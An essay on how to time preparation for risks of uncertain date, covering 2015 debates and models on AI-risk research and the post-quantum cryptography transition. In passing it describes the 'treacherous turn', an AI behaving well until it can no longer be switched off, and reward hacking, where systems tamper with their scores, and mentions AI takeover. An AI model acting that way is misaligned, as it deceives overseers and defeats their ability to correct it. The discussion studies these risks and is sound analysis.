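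The hard part is judging how well work on one scenario applies to others. Sandberg suggests starting from Hanson's scenario and looking for the smallest changes in its assumptions that would overturn its conclusions. He thinks the main economic argument is robust. If people can copy workers as cheaply as software, the economy will probably grow radically, whether the workers are ems or ordinary AI. Hanson's claim that ems would have mostly the same range of desires as humans applies much less well to other scenarios, because it depends on ems being copies of human brains.

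## Risk from AI as seen in 2015: planning for an unknown date

Hanson and Sandberg asked how to divide a fixed amount of effort among possible futures. But the amount available also depends on which future happens. If a technology takes fifty years to arrive, people now at school will have whole careers to prepare for it, whereas if it takes ten, hardly anyone will have time except those already at work.

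In 2015, people disagreed about whether it was too early to study how AI more capable than humans might cause a catastrophe. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) lists two institutes with budgets of roughly $1 million a year each, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, along with a few newer organisations. Many researchers were willing to start. Elon Musk had just given $10 million for research, and more than 300 applicants had asked for almost $100 million in total.

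### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, thought it was far too early to work on the risk. In *The case against killer robots*, a February 2015 interview in Splinter, he said he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. If people settled Mars, overpopulation might become a serious problem there in hundreds of years, but it wasn't productive to work on it now. Evil AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away, and he didn't know how to work on it productively.

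Ng was also more worried about machines taking people's jobs, and he later complained that hype about evil AI was covering up this much more serious issue (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2017).

Not knowing how to help is a better reason to wait than the technology being far off. A commenter on Scott Alexander's blog suggested that if Alan Turing had tried to solve computer hacking in 1945, he might have advised people to lock up their punch cards so that German spies couldn't read them. Alexander replied in Slate Star Codex (2015) that researchers were trying to identify problems that would affect many possible designs, and that nobody was proposing to write a conscience for a machine of 2075. One such problem is wireheading, in which a system that learns from rewards takes control of the reward signal instead of doing its task. People with electrodes in certain parts of the brain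 do something similar when they press the stimulation button thousands of times an hour.

Alexander also doubted that waiting would always make the problem clearer. An AI system might behave well until people could no longer switch it off, and then behave differently. Nick Bostrom calls this a "treacherous turn". In that case, tests on weaker systems would give false reassurance. Even so, Alexander was only about 50% confident that useful research was already possible.

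Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a leading AI textbook, replied to Ng by name in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019). He argues that when to start depends on how long preparation takes as well as on when the problem will occur. If astronomers found an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work. He also rejects the comparison with Mars, because nobody was trying to move billions of people there, while researchers were already spending huge sums on making AI more capable. He thinks a closer comparison is planning to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe.

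Russell's rule is a good answer to anyone who thinks a distant problem can always wait, but it gives no reason to start today if preparation takes 20 years and the problem is 200 years away. The asteroid in his example also has a known date and form, so engineers could direct their work well. Ng complained that he couldn't do that with AI.

Other sceptics relied more on the date. In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, surveyed AI researchers and found that 67.5% thought superintelligence was more than 25 years away. He called this "beyond the foreseeable horizon". In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Dafoe and Russell (2016) replied that by this logic people should ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change too. They also recalled that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine" in September 1933,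 less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. An eminent expert can therefore be badly wrong about feasibility, though one case isn't enough to estimate how often that happens.

GiveWell gave a more careful reason for waiting. The largest risks were probably at least a couple of decades away, so others might do the most important work later, with a better understanding of the risks, and make early efforts redundant. GiveWell still favoured preparing, because many researchers gave a 10% chance that machines would be able to do most human jobs within ten years, a mature field would take years to build, and some of the work would help with nearer problems such as surveillance.

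### Ord's case for working later

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord had already explained why timing matters so much for work against dangers that could destroy humanity or its future. He describes someone who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer. She might later learn that AI wasn't the greatest danger, that another part of AI mattered more, that ordinary AI researchers would have solved her problem anyway, or that she should have worked on policy. Ord calls this nearsightedness, because people see the form and likelihood of a distant problem less clearly than those of a near one.

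He took his dates from a survey in which the median expert gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040. Among the most prominent researchers, the median date was 2050. With those dates 25 to 35 years away, he thought specific research could plausibly be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

Even well-aimed work is worth less if later researchers would have done it anyway. Suppose someone spends a year now solving a problem that others would have solved in 2035. Her solution frees them to do something else, so it is worth only as much as that extra task, which may be minor in a crowded field. If better tools would have let them solve the problem in a month, she saves them only a month. But if the technology arrives before 2035, nobody else would have solved the problem in time, and her work keeps its full value.

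Ord thinks some kinds of work are worth more when people do them early:

- Course setting means finding out whether a field is heading in the wrong direction. An early correction improves everything that follows.
- Self-improvement includes training, better organisation and political influence, which people can use for longer if they acquire them sooner.
- Growth means using today's effort to recruit people or raise money for later. Ord thinks an hour of early recruitment could well produce a hundred hours of later work.
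- Serial work also needs an early start, but Ord is least sure about this reason, because the examples he knew from business needed a head start of only a couple of years.

Nearsightedness is also less of a drawback when building up money, skills and allies, because people can redirect these when they understand the problem better. Ord recommended focusing on course setting, self-improvement and growth for the next decade and leaving most research on specific risks for later. He allowed for some early research to test whether a risk is credible, attract academics and keep a movement from becoming too abstract to hold its supporters.

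Growth takes time, however. If an hour of recruitment compounds at 20% a year, it becomes a hundred hours after about 25 years, but only six after ten. Ord's advice therefore suits a technology that is decades away much better than one that might arrive within ten years.

### Cotton-Barratt's two models

Ord had asked for quantitative models, and Owen Cotton-Barratt produced two the following year. His *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015) compares work that helps if human-level AI comes within 20 years with work that helps if it comes in 20 to 70 years. He leaves out the possibility that it takes longer or never comes, because present work probably matters less in those cases.

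As in his earlier work on problems of unknown difficulty, he assumes logarithmic returns, so an extra unit of work adds a benefit proportional to 1/*r*, where *r* is the total effort people will have made by the time they need a solution. He also assumes that *r* will be larger if AI comes later, because more people will have had more time to work on the problem.

The value of an extra unit of work also depends on *p*, the chance that the scenario happens, and *n*, a correction for how well people can aim their work today. With *S* for soon and *L* for later, the first model gives

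value of soon-work ÷ value of later-work = (*p*ₛ/*p*ₗ) × (*n*ₛ/*n*ₗ) × (*r*ₗ/*r*ₛ)

Cotton-Barratt asked researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute to estimate each ratio. Their median estimates were 0.22 for the probabilities, 1.5 for aim and 10 for total effort:

0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3

So work for early arrival is worth about three times as much, although early arrival is less than a quarter as likely. Nearsightedness favours work for early arrival here, because researchers who have to choose a problem today can see the near one more clearly. Ord had used nearsightedness as a reason to do specific research later.

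The first model assumes that today's work doesn't affect how much work people do later. Cotton-Barratt thought this was wrong, so his second model makes the opposite assumption. Every piece of work attracts more, and a person who raises the total work done so far by 1% keeps it 1% higher in every later year. With logarithmic returns, a 1% increase is worth the same whether the total is large or small, so the arrival date no longer matters. An extra unit is a larger percentage of a small field, so the second model needs only the probabilities and *h*, the work that people have already done on each problem:

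(*p*ₛ/*p*ₗ) × (*h*ₗ/*h*ₛ) = 0.22 × 3 = 0.66

In this model, work for late arrival is about 1.5 times as valuable as work for early arrival. Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay somewhere between the two models and concluded that the two kinds of work had similar value, with the results weakly favouring more work for early arrival. In both models, early arrival deserves more attention than its probability alone suggests, because even the lower ratio of early to late value, 0.66, is three times the ratio of the probabilities.

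The estimates are a weak basis for anything more precise. Only five people estimated most of the ratios, and they did so without discussion. The first model gives 0.12 if we use the lowest answer to each question and 153 if we use the highest.

Cotton-Barratt also expected people to neglect early scenarios for a social reason. When something with a 1% chance of happening doesn't happen, people usually look back and think the chance was practically zero. Someone who had spent twenty years preparing would appear to have wasted them, which discourages people from starting. He also warned that if advocates of early preparation sounded too confident and AI didn't arrive when they expected, fewer people might listen to warnings about a later arrival.

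### A small example and what reverses it

Suppose that AI has a 10% chance of arriving early, after people have put 10 units of effort into that scenario, and a 90% chance of arriving late, after 300 units. Each unit of work helps in only one scenario. With logarithmic returns, an extra unit is worth the scenario's probability divided by its total effort:

- early arrival: 0.1/10 = 0.01
- late arrival: 0.9/300 = 0.003

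An extra unit of effort is worth more than three times as much when spent on the unlikely scenario, early arrival. With a fixed workforce and logarithmic returns, early arrival would get 10% of the effort. But if later workers will supply 300 units for late arrival regardless of what anyone does today, the first 33 units of present effort should all go to early arrival.

Fairly modest changes can reverse the result. Each row of the table changes one assumption.

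| Change to the example | Extra unit for early arrival | Extra unit for late arrival |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.010 | 0.003 |
| Work for early arrival is so badly aimed that it is a fifth as useful | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| The workforce never grows, so 10 units in ten years become only 50 in fifty | 0.010 | 0.018 |
| Early arrival has a 2% chance | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| Each unit of work for late arrival attracts four more | 0.010 | 0.015 |
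| Value grows as the square root of effort | 0.016 | 0.026 |
| Late effort is equally likely to total 20 or 580 units | 0.010 | 0.023 |

The original result holds as long as work for early arrival is at least 30% as well aimed as work for late arrival. It also requires late effort to total more than 90 units, nine times the early total, because late arrival is nine times as likely. Ng would have rejected the 10% chance of early arrival, and if the chance were below about 3%, he would have been right to prefer work for late arrival.

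In the last row, the average late total is still 300 units, but the average value of an extra unit rises about eightfold because a unit is worth so much more if the total turns out to be 20. Cotton-Barratt makes this point about averages in his report. Someone who expects the field to grow but isn't sure of it therefore has more reason to prepare for late arrival than the average total suggests. He also warns that his models' results depend heavily on the assumption of logarithmic returns, which the square-root row confirms.

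Few projects are useful in only one scenario. A unit of work that is fully useful in both is worth 0.013, more than a unit specialised for either one. If it is only half as useful in each, it is worth 0.0065, which is more than a unit specialised for late arrival but less than one specialised for early arrival.

### What happened to the forecasts

Forecasters have recently made large errors about AI, mostly by underestimating progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with 18 months of results. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. He had also predicted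 that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September.

Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, were among those who underestimated progress most. AI researchers did better but also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months generally took six to 18 months.

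These errors are related, and many may come from a single mistake. Todd traces many of his own to early 2025, when it was unclear whether the faster progress of the previous year would last. He often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued. Anyone who made the same guess would have underestimated progress on nearly every question. Forecasts made in 2024 and 2025 also can't show whether people in 2015 had chosen sensible probabilities.

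Some forecasters made the opposite error. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, predicted that radiology would no longer be a profession within five years. In Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026), he explains that cheaper readings led hospitals to do more scans. He had also based his idea of the job on a former student who interpreted scans and never talked to patients. Computers learned to read scans, and US regulators have approved about a hundred such systems, but the profession is still growing.

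Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment or national income by 2026. Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, makes a similar distinction, arguing that people who predicted fast progress were right but that AI has not yet transformed the world. Someone preparing for AI therefore has to decide which arrival date matters. A safety researcher may need results by the time a system is capable enough to be dangerous, while a labour economist may have until employers reorganise their work around it.

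Cotton-Barratt's early period runs until 2035, so his question is still open. But opinion has moved a long way towards early arrival. Ord's *Broad timelines* (2026) reports that over five years, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus cut their average estimate of the time to human-level AI from about 50 years to about five. Daniel Kokotajlo, a well-known forecaster, gives a 63% chance that AI will match top experts at nearly all mental work by early 2033. The median estimate at the Future of Humanity Institute in 2015 implied about an 18% chance by 2035, assuming AI arrived within 70 years. That now looks low, and Ng's "hundreds of years" looks much less accurate.

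Ord's own median date for AI that transforms the world is 2038, close to the 2040 he took from the survey in 2014, though the definitions differ. The median is now 12 years away instead of 26, but he remains very uncertain about the date, giving an 80% chance that such AI arrives between three and 100 years from now.

### Which early work proved useful

Much of MIRI's early research was about ideal reasoners, including how a perfectly rational agent should make decisions when it faces copies of itself or can read another agent's program. This research has so far had little influence on how engineers train large neural networks. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder and for years the best-known advocate of such research, later concluded that advanced AI would come too soon for the research to have much effect. Others think he gave up on it too early, since a theory of agents could still help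 people understand systems that weren't built from it.

MIRI could easily have done worse by being more practical, because detailed engineering is at least as likely as abstract theory to focus too narrowly on current technology. A group that set out in 2010 to make the leading AI designs safer would have studied systems that neural networks largely displaced over the next few years.

Early descriptions of general problems have held up better. Alexander's 2015 examples included a program that evolved to tamper with its own score instead of improving. Engineers now often see models find ways to score well without doing what the engineers wanted, which they call reward hacking. Early writers described this failure before today's systems existed, though they didn't supply a solution.

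Cotton-Barratt's suggestions for work in case AI arrived early also turned out fairly well. In *Report—Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015), he proposed studying the most plausible designs, finding ways to contain an AI system, and collecting good data on human values in case machines could learn values easily. He said all three were worth trying even though they might turn out to be useless. Companies now train their models on people's judgements of which answers are better, which resembles his third idea, although they might have thought of it without him.

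The kinds of work Ord preferred, growth and course setting, have had visible results. In *Broad timelines* he recalls meeting Allan Dafoe about ten years earlier, when Dafoe was trying to found a field called AI governance and Ord didn't know what the term meant. The field now has hundreds of practitioners. Ord also nearly decided not to write *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risk, because he feared AI would come too soon. Readers have since told him it led them to their careers. But Ord chose these examples himself, and people rarely write about failed attempts to start a field.

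Growth in the field can also do harm. In his retrospective *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo argues that what he calls pragmatic alignment research helped the three leading AI companies push towards human-level AI in the name of safety, until there was little meaningful difference between making AI safer and making it more capable. Ord had warned in 2014 that a movement might change its core values if it grew too fast. If Ngo is right, some of the recruits Ord counted as future labour for safety helped human-level AI arrive sooner. It is hard to know how much they contributed, because companies had strong commercial reasons to build such systems anyway.

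People still disagree about what more money would have achieved. Commenters on *What just happened?* dispute whether MIRI would have used extra funding in 2016 to pay for a small team trying to build a self-improving AI, or whether its leaders had already lost hope by then.

### Judging the 2015 decision

A good result doesn't show that a decision was right at the time. Suppose a project costs 1 unit and is worth 30 if AI arrives early and nothing otherwise. If the chance of early arrival is 10%, the project is worth 3 on average, so a funder should pay for it even though it will fail nine times in ten. If the chance is 2%, the project is worth only 0.6 on average, and the funder should refuse. Funding it at 2% would be a mistake even if AI then arrived early.

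Early arrival gives some evidence about which estimate was better. It is ten times as likely if the true chance was 20% as if it was 2%, so someone who had found the two estimates equally credible should now be about 91% confident in the higher one. But this judgement uses information from 2026 that people in 2015 didn't have.

Judging the research itself is even harder, because we would have to know what would have happened without it. If advanced AI turns out to be safe, the problem may have been easier than people feared, and if it causes a disaster, earlier research may still have made that disaster less likely.

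We can judge people more fairly by looking for mistakes they could have noticed at the time. Todd admits he was wrong to treat a rise from 2% to 4% on a test as a small step, because on the curve that AI progress had been following, it was as large as a rise from 10% to 20%. He could have seen this from the data he already had. But he couldn't have been sure in early 2025 that the faster trend would continue, so guessing halfway between the two trends was defensible, even though it turned out to be wrong.

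One part of Ng's position does poorly on the same test. In 2015 he could reasonably say that current methods wouldn't lead to human-level AI, and many experts agreed. But he also said he didn't know when dangerous AI would come, so he couldn't be confident that it was hundreds of years away. His claim that nobody knew how to work on the problem was more reasonable, and MIRI's results partly support it.

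### Whether early arrival gives people more influence

In 2025 and 2026, as early arrival came to seem more likely, people began to question whether they would also have more influence if AI arrived early. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), by Mia Taylor and William MacAskill, compares 2027, 2035 and 2045 as dates by which AI might fully automate AI research. Taylor and MacAskill accept Cotton-Barratt's point that fewer people can prepare for the earliest date. But they argue that preventing AI from seizing power is worth more if the future that follows is likely to go well, and that how likely that is also depends on the date.

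Taylor and MacAskill expect a sudden transition in 2027 to leave institutions little time to react and to make it easier for a few people to take control. They think China is more likely to lead by 2045, which they expect to strengthen authoritarian governments. Each of them estimated the chances of avoiding several such failures and multiplied them. Their estimates make the future after a 2035 transition about 30% to 50% more valuable than the future after a 2027 transition. Reducing the risk of an AI takeover by one percentage point in 2035 would therefore do as much good as reducing it by about 1.5 points in 2027.

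Taylor and MacAskill think experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well achieve this, and should concentrate on early arrival. Funders should plan for arrival closer to 2035, because it would be hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully in two years. People trying to improve the future in ways other than preventing a takeover should plan for later dates still. In 2015, money and people were both scarce. After a decade of growth, money is much easier to find than experienced people, so a researcher and a funder with the same beliefs about the date may now need to plan for different scenarios.

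The paper expresses little confidence in its numbers, and says that estimates made on another day might have shown the future to be most valuable if AI arrives early. Its better point is that influence depends on more than the number of people working on the problem.

A June 2026 post on the EA Forum defends giving priority to early arrival with a calculation about careers. It assigns 15% of the important decisions about AI to the years before 2029, 45% to 2029 to 2036, and 40% to later years. It then triples the weight of the first period and divides the weight of the last by three, arguing that early work is more neglected and easier to target. This gives the period before 2029 about 44% of the total weight.

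The post applies this to someone considering a two-year master's degree that would make her 40% more effective from 2029 to 2036. In a simplified calculation, she gives up her influence over the first 15% of decisions and gains 40% of the next 45%, which is 18%, so the degree is worthwhile. With the adjusted weights, she gives up 44% and gains about 17%, so she should start work now. Starting now is better if work before 2029 is worth more than 1.2 times as much as work in the following period. The post uses a factor of three, which comes from a survey on a slightly different question, but this could be far too high without changing her choice.

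Ord thinks people already working on AI risk may be preparing too much for early arrival. He estimates that even a book, which takes about five years to have an effect, keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have had, because there is only a one-in-five chance that AI will arrive first. He accepts that present neglect gives direct work an extra advantage, but guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to have an effect, it remains the best about half the time. He would still like governments and universities to do much more to prepare for early arrival.

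A commenter on Ord's essay replies that research for early arrival usually remains useful if AI comes late, but research for late arrival is less useful if AI comes early. Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, adds that people who prepare for early arrival can change their plans if it doesn't happen, while those who prepare for late arrival may run out of time. This doesn't hold for serial work such as building a community, which people can't rush at the end.

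Delaney also shows that people can disagree about which date to plan for because they disagree about how dangerous AI is. If someone thinks AI will probably be safe, most of the remaining risk may come from AI arriving unusually early, when nobody is ready, so she should prepare for that. If she thinks disaster is very likely, an early arrival may be nearly hopeless, and she could do more good by preparing for a later date with a better chance of success. Delaney leans towards planning for the date by which AI has a 30% chance of arriving, but thinks people already at AI companies should plan for earlier dates and school students for later ones.

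## Quantum computers and encryption: when an unknown date is a reason to start

Cryptographers have known since 1994 that a large quantum computer would break everyday encryption, but they still don't know when anyone will build one. People planning for AI in 2015 were unsure not only of the date but also of what form the danger would take.

When a browser connects to a bank, they use public-key encryption to agree on a secret key. In RSA, one of the most widely used systems, the public key contains the product of two large prime numbers, and anyone who can find the primes can read the messages. *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026) estimates that the best attack on a 2,048-bit key with ordinary computers would take about 2¹¹² operations. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a much faster method for quantum computers, which works by finding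 how often a sequence repeats. To factor 15, for example, one can divide successive powers of 2 by 15, which leaves the remainders 2, 4, 8, 1, 2, 4, 8, 1. The sequence repeats every four steps, so 2⁴ − 1 is a multiple of 15, and it splits into (2² − 1)(2² + 1) = 3 × 5. With a 2,048-bit number, ordinary computers can't find the repeat, but a large quantum computer could. A similar method breaks elliptic-curve systems, the main alternative to RSA. Spies can copy encrypted messages now and keep them until such a machine exists, so a message sent today is already exposed if it must still be secret then.

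### Mosca's inequality

Michele Mosca, a professor at the University of Waterloo and co-founder of the security company evolutionQ, proposed a simple rule for when to start switching to new encryption. Mosca and Piani (2024), in *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024*, state it in terms of three periods:

- *x* is the number of years the data must stay secret.
- *y* is the number of years needed to switch systems.
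- *z* is the number of years until an attacker has the machine.

If *x* + *y* > *z*, the switch is already late. An organisation that starts switching today will send its last vulnerable message *y* years from now, and that message must stay secret for another *x* years.

Nobody knows *z*, but we can restate the rule as a probability:

chance of being late = P(*z* < *x* + *y*)

Suppose a hospital must keep its records secret for 10 years and needs 8 years to switch. It will be late if the machine arrives within 18 years. For the *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, Mosca and Piani asked 26 experts how likely the machine was to arrive within various periods. The experts chose from ranges of probability, so the report averages the low ends and the high ends separately. These averages were 28% and 49% for arrival within 10 years, and 51% and 70% within 15. Even the low average is above 50%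 within 15 years, so by these estimates the hospital, with its 18 years, is more likely than not to be late.

The survey is a rough guide. In a review, the security consultant Marin Ivezic (2026) points out that the number of respondents fell from 37 in 2023 to 26, and that none were based in China. One answer range spanned 30% to 70%, so a few people changing their answers could shift the average a lot. Mosca's company also sells help with the switch. *Quantum Horizon* (2026), a study of the threat to cryptocurrencies, gives a later date for the machine, most likely in the 2040s. Even on that forecast, the hospital has a substantial chance of being late, because 18 years from 2026 is 2044.

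### Why uncertainty can favour starting

If the hospital knew that the machine would arrive in exactly 25 years, it could wait seven years before starting. If the machine were equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 50 years, the expected wait would still be 25 years, but there would be a 36% chance of it arriving within the 18 years the hospital needs. Even with a 20% chance that nobody ever builds it, that figure would be 29%. So when the expected date is further away than the time needed, uncertainty about the date strengthens the case for starting now.

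When the expected date is near, uncertainty improves the hospital's chances instead. If the machine were due in exactly 12 years, the hospital would certainly be late. If it were equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 24 years, the hospital would have a 25% chance of being in time.

The benefit of starting early depends on which messages a delay would expose. The chance of being late doesn't measure this, because some of the damage is already unavoidable. Today's messages must stay secret for 10 years, and if spies have copied them, the hospital can't protect them by switching later. If the hospital waits five years before starting, it sends another five years of vulnerable messages, between years 8 and 13. Each of these has at least a 51–70% chance that the machine arrives while its contents still matter. The hospital should also consider how likely anyone is to copy the messages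 and how much harm their release would do, so psychiatric records may justify an early start even if appointment reminders don't.

Digital signatures, which show who sent a message or wrote a piece of software, are slightly less urgent. An attacker usually can't use a forged signature until the machine exists, so *x* is roughly zero and only the 8 years of switching count. The survey's estimate for 10 years is 28–49%, so the chance of being late is at most that.

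### From a call for proposals to deadlines

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets encryption standards that companies and governments use around the world. In December 2016 it asked cryptographers to propose replacements that would resist quantum computers. In 2015 Mosca had estimated a one-in-seven chance that someone would break 2,048-bit RSA by 2026, and an even chance by 2031. NIST therefore began when a break within ten years seemed possible but unlikely.

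NIST accepted 69 proposals for the first round. Cryptographers then spent years trying to break them and presented their results at conferences that NIST's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2017) lists from 2018 onwards. NIST published the first three standards in August 2024. ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA and SLH-DSA are for digital signatures.

The deadlines for retiring the old systems are still changing. NIST's 2024 draft plan discouraged their use after 2030 and banned it after 2035. The final version, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), came out in October. It discourages RSA and elliptic-curve systems of every approved key size after 2030, according to Ivezic's *NIST IR 8547 Final* (2026). MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports that US agencies must switch their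 most important systems to the new key agreement by the end of 2030 and to the new signatures by the end of 2031, and switch the rest by 2035. Britain also aims to finish by 2035.

The process takes 19 years from the call for proposals to the final deadline. If NIST had waited until 2025 and worked at the same pace, the standards would have appeared in 2033 and the final deadline would have been 2044. In a 2024 interview with AIwire, NIST said that nobody knew the date for certain, but that the problem had to be solved 10 to 15 years in advance to protect information long-term.

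### How large the machine must be

Physical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, make frequent errors, so engineers must combine many of them into one reliable "logical" qubit. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) estimated that breaking a 2,048-bit RSA key would take 20 million physical qubits. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (Gidney, 2025) lowered the estimate to under a million without assuming better hardware.

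Gidney, who works at Google, reduced the number of qubits in three ways. He broke the calculation into arithmetic on the remainders left by small primes and kept only the leading digits of the result, which cut the number of logical qubits from about 6,190 to 1,400. He packed idle logical qubits more densely, using 430 physical qubits for each instead of 1,352. He also used a more compact method to prepare the special quantum states that the hardest operations consume. But the calculation would take about five days instead of eight hours.

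Gidney saw no way to cut the number of qubits tenfold again under the same hardware assumptions. Within a year, *The Pinnacle Architecture* (2026) changed those assumptions, using a design that links distant qubits on the chip, and estimated fewer than 100,000. In October 2026, *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, by Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, estimated 22,593 using a type of qubit that rarely suffers one of the two main kinds of error.

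| Estimate | Physical qubits | Running time | Million qubit-days | Hardware assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours | 6.7 | Flat grid with links between neighbours |
| Gidney, 2025 | Under 1 million | About 5 days | Under 5 | The same |
| *The Pinnacle Architecture*, February 2026 | Under 100,000 | About a month | About 3 | Long-distance links |
| Pappalardo and colleagues, October 2026 | 22,593 | 3.14 days | 0.07 | Qubits almost free of one kind of error |

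The fourth column multiplies the number of qubits by the running time. From 2019 to 2025 the number of qubits fell at least twentyfold, but the product fell by only about a third, so most of the saving came from running a smaller machine for longer. A smaller machine still helps an attacker because it is easier to build.

The 2026 figures depend on hardware that doesn't exist. Google's *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) objects that the Pinnacle design needs up to ten links per qubit, and that nobody has an efficient way to decode its errors. The October design needs qubits that go about 100 years without one kind of error, far longer than anyone has measured. If they go only an hour without that error, the estimate rises to about 45,000 qubits. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) gives the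 lowest figure, for a design that uses atoms as qubits.

AI has also begun to reduce the computation needed. In November 2026, *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis* used a language model to search for better circuits. The search cut the number of Toffolis, the most resource-intensive operations, to below a billion, up to 78.6% fewer than in Gidney's design.

These reductions make it risky to wait for hardware to reach a certain size before switching. Suppose a planner in 2019 had decided to start switching once somebody built a machine with 2 million qubits, a tenth of the number then thought necessary to break the encryption. After Gidney's 2025 paper, half as many would have been enough, so an attack could have come before the switch began. Gidney doesn't expect a large enough machine by 2030 but still supports the 2030 and 2035 deadlines, because he prefers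 security "to not be contingent on progress being slow".

### Whether the early work was well aimed

Starting early would have done little good if the replacements were weak, and several candidates turned out to be weak. In July 2022 NIST kept SIKE, a system based on maps between elliptic curves, for another round of study. Later that month Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven showed how to recover its secret keys. Breaking the smallest version took about an hour on a single core of an ordinary processor. Ward Beullens of IBM had already broken Rainbow, a finalist for digital signatures, in a weekend on a laptop.

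SIKE would have been worse than the system it was meant to replace, because an attacker could break it with an ordinary computer. Its basic method had been public since 2011, and the attack used a theorem from 1997, but cryptographers took 11 years to connect the two. A government that had adopted SIKE alone in 2018 would have made its messages less secure. The failure supports studying replacements early, because early study left time to find the flaw, but it is also a reason not to adopt one too soon.

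Engineers can reduce the danger by using old and new systems together, so that an attacker must break both. Google and Cloudflare did this when they tested SIKE on real internet connections in 2019. Researchers later broke SIKE, but the elliptic-curve system will still protect the messages from that test until somebody builds a large quantum computer.

The standards NIST did choose came under new scrutiny on 30 November 2026, when Anthropic published four papers on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. ML-KEM and ML-DSA rely on problems about structured lattices, whose extra patterns make encryption faster. One of the papers describes a quantum algorithm, found by an unreleased AI model, that solves some of these problems in quasi-polynomial time, so the work required grows much more slowly with the size of the problem than cryptographers had believed.

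The attack's advantage appears only for keys far larger than those in use. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, an independent panel of 21 cryptographers, found that at real key sizes it would take far more computation than known attacks. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) reports that the attack would need a number of quantum operations at least 302 digits long. The best recent circuit for breaking RSA needs fewer than a billion of its most resource-intensive operations. The group therefore warned against delaying the switch to quantum-resistant encryption, because a delay would prolong the use of systems that are much easier to break.

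But the result did weaken the case for structured lattices. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) quotes a statement in which Anthropic said it had less long-term confidence in them, although three of its papers increased its confidence in unstructured ones. The review group expects the attack to improve but doesn't know whether it could ever become practical. If it did, longer keys would be a poorer defence than expected. According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*, the group's assessment included a request that NIST prioritise more varied systems, even less efficient ones.

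NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards and told organisations to "aggressively accelerate" the switch. According to Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography*, NIST will also retire the old systems earlier than planned, but it has not yet given new dates. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond*, however, argues that there is plenty of time to continue the switch and change course if necessary.

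The old systems may also face a threat that doesn't depend on a quantum computer. On 2 December US security agencies announced that recent discoveries by AI companies had implications for encryption now in use, though they saw no immediate or widespread threat. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, says the warnings concerned unpublished work at OpenAI and Anthropic, separate from the lattice papers. He also reports that the next day Google and Mozilla announced a move away from a common elliptic curve. Until the work is public, outsiders can't judge how serious it is. If it does weaken RSA or elliptic curves, the replacements will have proved useful against a danger that hardly anyone was considering in 2016.

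### What several routes are worth

Suppose that each of three replacement systems has a 20% chance of failing, and that the failures are independent. The chance that all three fail is 0.8%, compared with 20% for a single system. But if all three rely on the same mathematical problem, and there is a 10% chance that somebody solves it, the chance of losing all of them is at least 10%, however many more systems of the same kind are added.

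By this measure NIST did fairly well with signatures and less well with key agreement. SLH-DSA relies on hash functions, which turn data of any length into a short fingerprint, so the lattice attack doesn't affect it. ML-KEM was the only key-agreement system among the 2024 standards. In March 2025 NIST chose a backup, HQC, which relies on error-correcting codes instead of lattices. It had this option because cryptographers had been studying several approaches since the first round.

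The failures of SIKE and Rainbow are good evidence for this approach, because few people could have picked the survivors in 2016. But it worked partly because cryptographers could test each candidate immediately. They know Shor's algorithm and can look for quantum attacks on paper, and ordinary computers were enough to break SIKE and Rainbow. This kept nearsightedness from doing much harm. Several teams studying the politics of atomically precise manufacturing would have no similar way to find out which of them was wrong.

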